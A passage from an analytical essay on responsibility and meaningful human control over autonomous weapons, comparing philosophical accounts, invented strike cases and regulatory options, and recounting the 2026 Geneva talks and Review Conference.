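Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *tracing* condition requires that an outcome can always be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. They must also be in a position to see that others may rightly blame them for those effects.

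Whether the valley case meets the tracing condition depends on how strictly we read the words "in a position to understand". Nobody in the case understood the danger, so on a strict reading the condition fails and the army should not have used the munition. On a looser reading, the commander may satisfy it, since he could have asked for the annex and kept the check on aid workers. The looser reading depends on how much a busy commander must be able to find out, which the condition doesn't specify.

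The two conditions are mainly requirements for design. An army can use them to find out before a strike that its arrangements are inadequate, which it can't do with a criminal trial. They also don't require the responsible person to be the last one to act, so either a designer or an operator could satisfy the tracing condition.

### Limits set in advance

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that autonomous weapons can't meet the tracking condition. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) disagrees in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, using the example of a thermostat. He sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and then a colleague visits who has a medical condition and needs the room warmer. The thermostat can't detect this reason or respond to it. Wood still controls the thermostat, and if the colleague falls ill, it is because Wood forgot to adjust it.

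The example shows that someone can control a device that doesn't respond to moral reasons. The example is less effective if the "system" that has to track reasons includes the people who set the device, because Wood could have taken account of his colleague. Even then, nobody could respond to a reason that arose after the last chance to change the setting, which is what worries critics of autonomous weapons.

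Wood's own account is about weapons that nobody can guide or stop once they are in use. He borrows a distinction between the *policy loop*, in which people set the rules that a weapon will follow, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that people need to be in the policy loop but don't need to be in the firing loop. One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A user who knows this can limit what it might do by keeping it away from farmland, or by sending it out at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working. The user can also require matching readings from several sensors before the weapon attacks, or load a list of markings that identify things it must never strike.

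Wood calls a weapon "will-extending" when its user understands it and chooses its limits well. The user wants to destroy the tanks in a certain area, and the weapon destroys them for him. It may still hit a bulldozer, just as a soldier who throws a grenade into a building may hit a civilian he couldn't see. Wood thinks that in both cases the person controls the weapon and is responsible for the risk he took.

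He contrasts this with "will-offloading" systems, and his main example is decision-support software. An analyst who approves every strike but defers to the program's recommendations makes no real choice. This reverses the usual ranking, in which a weapon that needs a person's approval is under more human control than one that doesn't. Much of the evidence on hurried reviewers supports him, though the results for the West Point cadets do not.

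Wood's theory would make the commander responsible for the valley strike, since he approved the area and the hours, but it is unclear whether he controlled the munition. Wood writes that "competence is key", meaning that users must know a weapon well enough to foresee what it will do. This commander didn't know about the drilling trucks, which suggests that he lacked control. But Wood argues elsewhere that a person who fires blindly into the air still controls his weapon and uses that control negligently, which suggests that the commander had control and misused it. The second reading is better for assigning blame, because otherwise a commander could escape responsibility by learning less about his weapons.

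### Whether choosing a class of target counts as deciding to kill

Heller agrees with Wood that machines don't decide anything. He argues that when an autonomous weapon kills, the decision to kill was made by whoever determined which kinds of people and objects it would attack. He thinks armies already accept such decisions. A Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range. Soldiers sometimes fire without a particular person in mind at a place where the enemy may be hiding, to see whether anyone moves or shoots back.

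In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) also accept that a machine doesn't decide as a person would. They ask whether programming a system whose exact targets nobody can know is the same as deciding to kill at the moment of the attack. They argue that the weapons that worry critics most choose from a far broader range of targets than a torpedo does. The soldier who fires into a hedge knows what it means to kill a human being, even if he doesn't know who is there. In an autonomous attack, no person with that understanding is present when the weapon selects its target.

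Their objection is right about decisions. The commander in the valley decided to destroy launchers and never decided anything about the drilling truck. He could still be responsible for what happened to it, just as someone who lays a mine on a road can be responsible for the death of a driver he never thought about. Heller may therefore be right that responsibility can lie with those who set the rules, while Schwarz and Renic are right that setting rules is a different act from judging a particular case. The second premise of the original objection fails to distinguish the two.

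Heller also writes of "the human—or humans" who determine the targets. In the valley, the supplier decided what the software would recognise as a launcher, the analyst proposed where to look, and the commander approved the area and the hours. Attributing the decision to people rather than the weapon still leaves the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for what several people did together.

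Much of Heller's article is about how often human soldiers are frightened, angry or mistaken. He concludes that critics must compare responsibility for autonomous weapons' mistakes with responsibility for soldiers' mistakes. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank is not guilty of a war crime, so he argues that autonomous weapons create a new problem only if they make such blameless mistakes more often than soldiers do. That is a fair test for criminal law, but nobody has the figures to apply it, and Schwarz and Renic point out that Heller relies partly on companies' claims about the accuracy of their own products.

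### Command in place of control

A few writers on military technology think the debate should be about command rather than control, a distinction that comes from military doctrine. As Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues describe Australian doctrine in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and is expected to make decisions and lead. Control is narrower and concerns how others carry out the commander's orders. Many Western forces practise "mission command", in which a commander explains what he wants to achieve and how much risk he accepts, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues argue that demands for meaningful human *control* assume machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail.

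The proposal usefully names a responsible person before anything goes wrong. But mission command depends on subordinates who understand the purpose of an order, notice when circumstances have made it pointless or unlawful, and can be punished if they abuse their freedom. A munition can't be punished, and in the valley it did neither of the other two things. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command. Heller reports that nearly all scholars think command responsibility does not apply between a commander and a machine. Unless states change the law, a commander who replaces a platoon with a machine may therefore face less criminal liability.

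Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", in which responsible people with the necessary authority would choose in advance what an autonomous system may do, with expert advice and without the pressure of an attack. The idea is borrowed from advance care directives, in which patients set out what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

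They would first have to learn how the system behaves through development, training, exercises and simulation. Devitt suggests slowing down fast systems in a simulator so that people can work through each step, and speeding up slow ones, such as an underwater vehicle that may go days without doing anything relevant. Before using a swarm, people could see how it had acted across many simulated risks. If something later went wrong, investigators could compare what the system did with what the directive allowed.

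A directive of this kind could have prevented the strike in the valley if the people who drew it up had tested the software on civilian trucks. It would also show who had accepted the risk. But the comparison with medicine is imperfect, because a patient makes choices about his own body, while the people who sign a control directive make choices about strangers who have agreed to nothing. Patients' directives also often fail to cover what happens to the patient, and this is even more likely with control directives in war. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can behave predictably enough, and offers a method for developing directives rather than specific legal limits.

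### Whom each account would name

The accounts give different answers about the drilling truck, partly because they are not all trying to assign blame.

| Account | Who answers for the strike | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Court | Probably nobody | No one intended an attack on civilians |
| Law of state responsibility | The state | Its army had both facts and cancelled a feasible check |
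| Thompson | The commander and the supplier, and to a lesser degree the analyst | Each could have expected a mistake of this kind |
| Elish | The operator, wrongly | He was nearest to the attack and had little control |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The commander, or nobody | It depends on what he was in a position to understand |
| Wood | The commander | He approved the limits within which the weapon acted |
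| Hepworth and colleagues | The commander | Responsibility comes with his position |
| Devitt | Whoever approved the directive, if there was one | They authorised the system's actions in advance |

The commander appears most often, although he neither chose the truck nor launched the munition. Under a strict version of the single-decision premise, the operator would be the one responsible, but the operator appears only as someone who may be blamed unfairly.

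Some of these answers would change if the same thing happened again. Suppose the army investigates and sends both the annex and the findings to every unit, and a month later another commander orders a midday search of a valley full of drilling trucks. Heller argues that users can hardly plead ignorance if they keep using a weapon they know has acted unpredictably. This commander would know of the risk, so a court that accepts recklessness could convict him, and the attack would be traceable to him under either reading of the tracing condition. Just as many people would have taken part, but one person with the authority to stop the attack would now know both facts.

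## What a rule on human control should apply to

Criminal courts and claims between states deal with a wrongful strike after people have died. Governments can also set rules beforehand, but then they must choose which part of the targeting process the rules cover. An invented case shows how much that choice matters.

An army's software proposes a building as the headquarters of an armed group, based on phone signals and an eight-month-old satellite image. An officer with a long queue of such proposals approves this one after twelve seconds. A pilot drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud onto the building's coordinates. The group left five months ago, and families have since moved in.

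One person approved the target and another released the bomb, so on the standard definition no autonomous weapon took part.

### The last human interaction with the weapon

In the Geneva talks, Estonia and Finland have referred to the last human interaction with a weapon. Every weapon has such a moment, and a regulator can look for it without first settling what it means to "select" a target. Nobody can correct a mistake after it, so a rule could require the person involved to know enough by then to foresee what the weapon will do.

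This would mainly restrict weapons that keep operating for a long time. A bomb released at 7,500 metres falls for about 40 seconds. A munition that circles for two hours leaves much more time for the facts to change, and a landmine may kill a farmer years after a soldier buried it. Estonia left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in December 2025 and Finland left in January 2026, both citing the threat from Russia.

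The building strike would probably comply. The interval is short, and the pilot can foresee where the bomb will land. He doesn't know who lives there, but a rule requiring him to know would also prohibit much ordinary bombing through cloud.

Inspectors could check the interval by comparing the time of the last command with the time of impact, but those records wouldn't show what the person knew. An army could also shorten the recorded interval by having an operator press "continue" every ten minutes.

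### Each attack

The research institute SIPRI and the ICRC ran a joint project on what human control requires in practice. Its report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), starts from the use of a weapon in a specific attack. It sets two requirements for the weapon's users, meaning the people who plan, decide on and carry out the attack. Users must be reasonably certain about the weapon's effects where they use it. They must also exercise judgement and intent in using force, which means having real influence over what the weapon does.

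Boulanin and colleagues accept Ekelhof's point that control may be spread across many people in the targeting cycle. But they insist that involvement at earlier stages can't replace control at the point of use, because the law requires judgements about the circumstances of a particular attack.

Boulanin and colleagues also adapt a scale by Amoroso and colleagues that resembles Sharkey's. They would normally count a system as remote-controlled if its software offers a list of targets or picks one for a person to approve. But if the person only rubber-stamps the machine's calculation, they say the system could be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

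On that reasoning, a rule about each attack could prohibit the strike on the building, even though the bomb did not select the target. The rule would need a test for adequate deliberation. The time taken is a poor test on its own, because twelve seconds may be enough to recognise a tank in a clear picture, but the officer could have studied an eight-month-old image for an hour without discovering the families. The officer needed to see the date of the image and to be free to ask for a new one.

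To check compliance, an army could log what each officer saw, what he could have asked for and how often he rejected a proposal. Foreign inspectors would rarely get to read such logs, since they reveal intelligence sources.

Staffing is easier to inspect. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run unmanned vehicles safely:

$$N_h = N_v + N_p + 1$$

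Here $N_v$ is the number of vehicles, $N_p$ is the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. Six drones with one payload each would need 13 people. An army that buys drones so that one operator can supervise six would break such a rule. But an army could have all 13 people in place and still give them too little to do. Boulanin and colleagues quote a Patriot commander who described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

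### Conditions set before activation

When nobody can watch each attack, a rule can limit what the weapon is able to do. Boulanin and colleagues divide the possible measures into three groups:

- *Limits on the weapon's parameters*, such as the type of target, the area and duration of the search, the number of munitions, and a mechanism that switches the weapon off if it leaves its area.
- *Control of the environment*, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping them out with barriers, warnings or an exclusion zone at sea.
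- *Control through human-machine interaction*, which lets a person supervise the weapon, override it or shut it down.

Boulanin and colleagues expect armed forces to need all three kinds of control in most situations, in proportions that depend on the weapon, the place and the people operating it. A ship's crew may have no time to intervene when many missiles attack at once, so the ship's weapons need tighter limits on their targets and surroundings. Planners also can't rely on human supervision if an enemy might jam the radio link. For weapons that target people, they think human involvement during the attack is likely to be necessary in all circumstances, since a fighter can surrender at any moment, even inside an exclusion zone.

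A weapon that searches a larger area for longer can be expected to make more mistakes, even if its software is equally accurate. Suppose that one civilian vehicle that looks like a target appears per square kilometre per hour, and that the weapon mistakes one in twenty of them for a target. If it searches four square kilometres for half an hour, it meets two such vehicles, and the expected number of mistakes is 0.1. If it searches 25 square kilometres for four hours, it meets 100, and the expected number is five. Limiting the weapon to one munition would cap mistaken attacks at one, but would do little to prevent that one.

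A regulator can test such limits before a war, for instance by checking that a munition turns back at the edge of its area. The limits are harder to verify afterwards, because a software update can alter them in minutes without changing how the weapon looks.

The guided bomb satisfies nearly any limit on target, area or duration. It is aimed at one set of coordinates, its area is one building, and it operates for 40 seconds. If the coordinates belong to the wrong target, tighter limits on the bomb would not prevent the error.

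The ICRC (2026) recommends a stricter limit on targets in a working paper for the expert group's final session. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the others to "military objectives by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a house becomes a military objective only if fighters use it or plan to, or because of where it stands. The proposal would therefore forbid autonomous weapons from attacking a building like the one in the example. It wouldn't apply to the strike in the example, because an officer approved the target, even though he checked nothing.

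### Rules that vary with the weapon and its use

Amoroso and Tamburrini also think that no single level of control suits every weapon. Their proposal is stricter than that of Boulanin and colleagues because, by default, people must either deliberate about each target themselves or actively choose among targets that a program suggests. Lower levels of control are allowed only as exceptions listed in an international agreement.

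They want any exception to preserve three functions of human control. A person must be able to stop a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack, it must remain possible to hold someone criminally responsible, and a moral agent must make the decisions that affect people's lives. A system that shoots down missiles approaching an inhabited area could qualify for an exception with only a human veto, because it attacks objects rather than people and because humans react too slowly to choose each target.

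Inspectors can check whether a given weapon and use are on a list, but states would have to negotiate every entry and could fill the list with weapons they already own. The approach of Boulanin and colleagues adapts better to situations nobody foresaw, though it leaves the armed force to judge which mix of measures is enough.

Which requirement applies to the building depends on when it became a target. If the software proposed it that morning, the default would apply, and twelve seconds of looking at a screen would hardly count as deliberation. If planners had approved it months earlier, Amoroso and Tamburrini's allowance for planned targets would apply, and the officer would only have needed to confirm that nothing relevant had changed. He would have failed to do that too, but such a failure is harder to notice under a rule that allows a quick confirmation.

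### The whole life cycle

In 2025, Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* described human control as a series of judgements by three groups. Developers choose the training data and design what an operator sees. Commanders decide whether and where to use the system, and arrange for testing and training. Operators guide the system, monitor it and stop it when something goes wrong. The article says operators have, in some ways, the least control, and recommends using the earlier stages to make up for operators' limitations.

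This approach addresses the causes of the building strike better than any rule about the bomb. A developer could have prevented the software from proposing a building based on an image more than a month old. A commander could have limited the queue so that the officer had time to ask questions. Either change would have protected many buildings.

States that are party to Additional Protocol I must already review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Just Security recommends involving lawyers from the start of development, because later they can only accept or reject what engineers have built. Procurement is another point for checks. Buyers specify the requirements for human-machine interaction at that stage, according to a SIPRI event description on the UNODA page for the 2026 talks. An inspector could ask to see the contract, test results and training records.

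However, states carry out these legal reviews themselves and seldom publish them. The bomb in the example may have passed its review decades ago, while the software may never have had one if the army treats it as an intelligence tool rather than a means of warfare.

A rule that covers everything may also fail to forbid any specific act. An army could document a judgement at every stage and still send the officer an outdated picture. Boulanin and colleagues address this by first asking what control a specific attack requires, and then what designers, buyers and trainers must do to make that control possible. They criticise delegates for treating all the phases as equally important. Just Security gives more weight to the earlier stages, and argues that a commander's limits on a mission can matter more than a last-minute intervention. The two approaches are compatible if a regulator judges the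 early work by whether the people carrying out the attack can use it.

### Software that proposes targets

A rule could also apply directly to decision-support systems. If it covered only autonomous weapons, armed forces would have an incentive to add a person who approves targets in name only. Under a treaty that prohibits a munition from choosing buildings by itself, an army could run the same recognition program on an officer's computer, have the officer press "approve" and send the munition to the coordinates. If the officer checks nothing, the people in the building are no safer.

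There are still good reasons to keep such software out of the weapons talks. The talks take place under a treaty on weapons, and if the treaty covered anything that helps someone choose a target, it would also cover maps, translation programs and spreadsheets of coordinates. The law already requires the officer to do everything feasible to verify the target, whatever tools he uses, so one can describe his twelve-second approval as a breach of an existing duty rather than a gap in the law. Foreign inspectors would need access to intelligence databases to check the software, which few governments would allow. Including the software would also give states that oppose any binding rule another subject to argue about.

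Some of this software may save lives, for instance by warning staff that a building is a school. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly acknowledges that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians" in certain circumstances. A badly written rule might discourage armed forces from using them to protect civilians.

A rule could draw a workable line by covering only software that nominates or ranks particular people or objects for attack. The appeal to existing duties is less convincing when the officer has no recent picture of the target and no time to request one, because he then can't verify it. The practical objections about access and delay are harder to answer, and they support having separate rules on decision-support systems. The General Assembly has dealt with military AI beyond weapons in separate resolutions since 2024.

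A narrower option would keep the rule within a treaty on weapons, which could state that an approval counts as human intervention only if the person had the information, time and authority to refuse. That would make it harder to present an autonomous weapon as a supervised one. Whether the treaty covered the building strike would depend on how closely the software and the bomb were connected. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components. A system might fit that description if it sends approved coordinates straight to a munition, but probably not if the officer reads them to a pilot over the radio.

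The drilling-truck case, in which a munition searched a valley for two hours and killed three well-diggers, gives a different pattern of results.

| What the rule applies to | Building approved in twelve seconds | Drilling truck in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Last human interaction | Probably allowed, since the bomb lands where the pilot expects | Probably forbidden, since nobody could foresee which truck the munition would hit |
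| Each attack | Forbidden if approval requires real deliberation | Forbidden, since nobody considered that truck |
| Conditions before activation | Allowed | Forbidden if the area had to be clear of civilians |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini's default | Forbidden if the target was new that day | Forbidden unless states had listed an exception |
| Life cycle | Forbidden if design rules ban old images | Forbidden if the commander had to know about the software's confusion |
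| Decision-support software | Forbidden if the rule requires an independent check | Not covered if no such software proposed the search |

Only a rule about the attack, the earlier design or the software reliably applies to the first case. Limits on the weapon matter much more in the second case, where a shorter search or an enforced exclusion zone could have saved the well-diggers.

### What states have agreed in Geneva

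The UN's expert group has described human control as spanning several stages since at least 2018. Its account from that year, as summarised by Boulanin and colleagues, runs from the study of a possible weapon through research, acquisition, deployment and use to an assessment afterwards. In 2019 the group affirmed eleven guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. Neither text specified how much control a person needs at any stage.

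The group's 2023 report, summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, was more concrete. It mentioned limits on the types of target and on the duration and geographical scope of an operation. These limits closely resemble the first group of measures in the SIPRI and ICRC proposal, and people can set them before activation.

Later drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and Reaching Critical Will reports that delegations were still arguing about its meaning in September 2025. Under this wording, a ship's missile defence and a weapon over a town could need different kinds of control, but each government could also decide what its own context requires. At a consultation in January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will, some participants complained that earlier agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had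 disappeared. Traceability matters especially because an investigator needs some record of how a system reached its target.

The text changed again in the final session. UNODA lists a revised draft dated 3 September 2026, the day before the group's last scheduled meeting, and the states reached agreement overnight. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* quotes the director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots as saying that states "substantially diluted" the text in the last hours. Reuters also reports that the United States had sought flexibility, including on human judgement.

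The adopted text is not binding, and states differ on what its references to control require. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said these references create no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also opposed using the text as the basis for a binding instrument.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

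The next decision fell to the Seventh Review Conference of the weapons convention, which met in Geneva from 16 November until early on the 21st. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. The ICRC said after the conference that, in October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiation of an instrument.

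Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations but did not succeed. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement that all the others want (AP, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Only 66 parties, just over half, were willing to negotiate.

The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible instrument over two years. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the new mandate allows the expert group to develop the text and recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol. The UN's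 disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said the way to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. The mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons, so a strike like the one on the building would still fall outside it unless states decide that a hurried approval doesn't count as human intervention.

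### National rules in the meantime

The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to international law. US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As with the Geneva phrase, the standard depends on what "appropriate" means in a given case, which is decided by the government that uses the weapon.

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy statement, Britain's Ministry of Defence calls for context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It says this could mean supervising the system in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. Its example is a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where a defensive system may have to fire faster than a person can react.

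The policy therefore allows some systems to choose targets within limits people have set. This is easy to defend for the ship, where the targets are missiles and few civilians are likely to be nearby. The same wording could cover a munition that searches a valley, although the risks are very different. A House of Lords committee examined the policy in 2023 and urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to ensure human control throughout their life cycle. The government declined to adopt a definition.

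### A treaty outside the convention

States that want binding rules don't have to wait for consensus. Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside the convention, after talks within it had disappointed them. They could do the same for autonomous weapons, or negotiate through the General Assembly, which can start negotiations by majority vote.

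The states in such a group could agree on stricter wording, such as a minimum standard for what an officer must know before approving a target. But the United States, Russia and China have joined neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty, and would probably stay out of this one too. The mine treaty did lead many armies to destroy their stocks, and inspectors could count the mines. A drone that waits for approval, however, may look identical to one that doesn't, so the parties would need to exchange test results and engagement records to know whether the others were complying.
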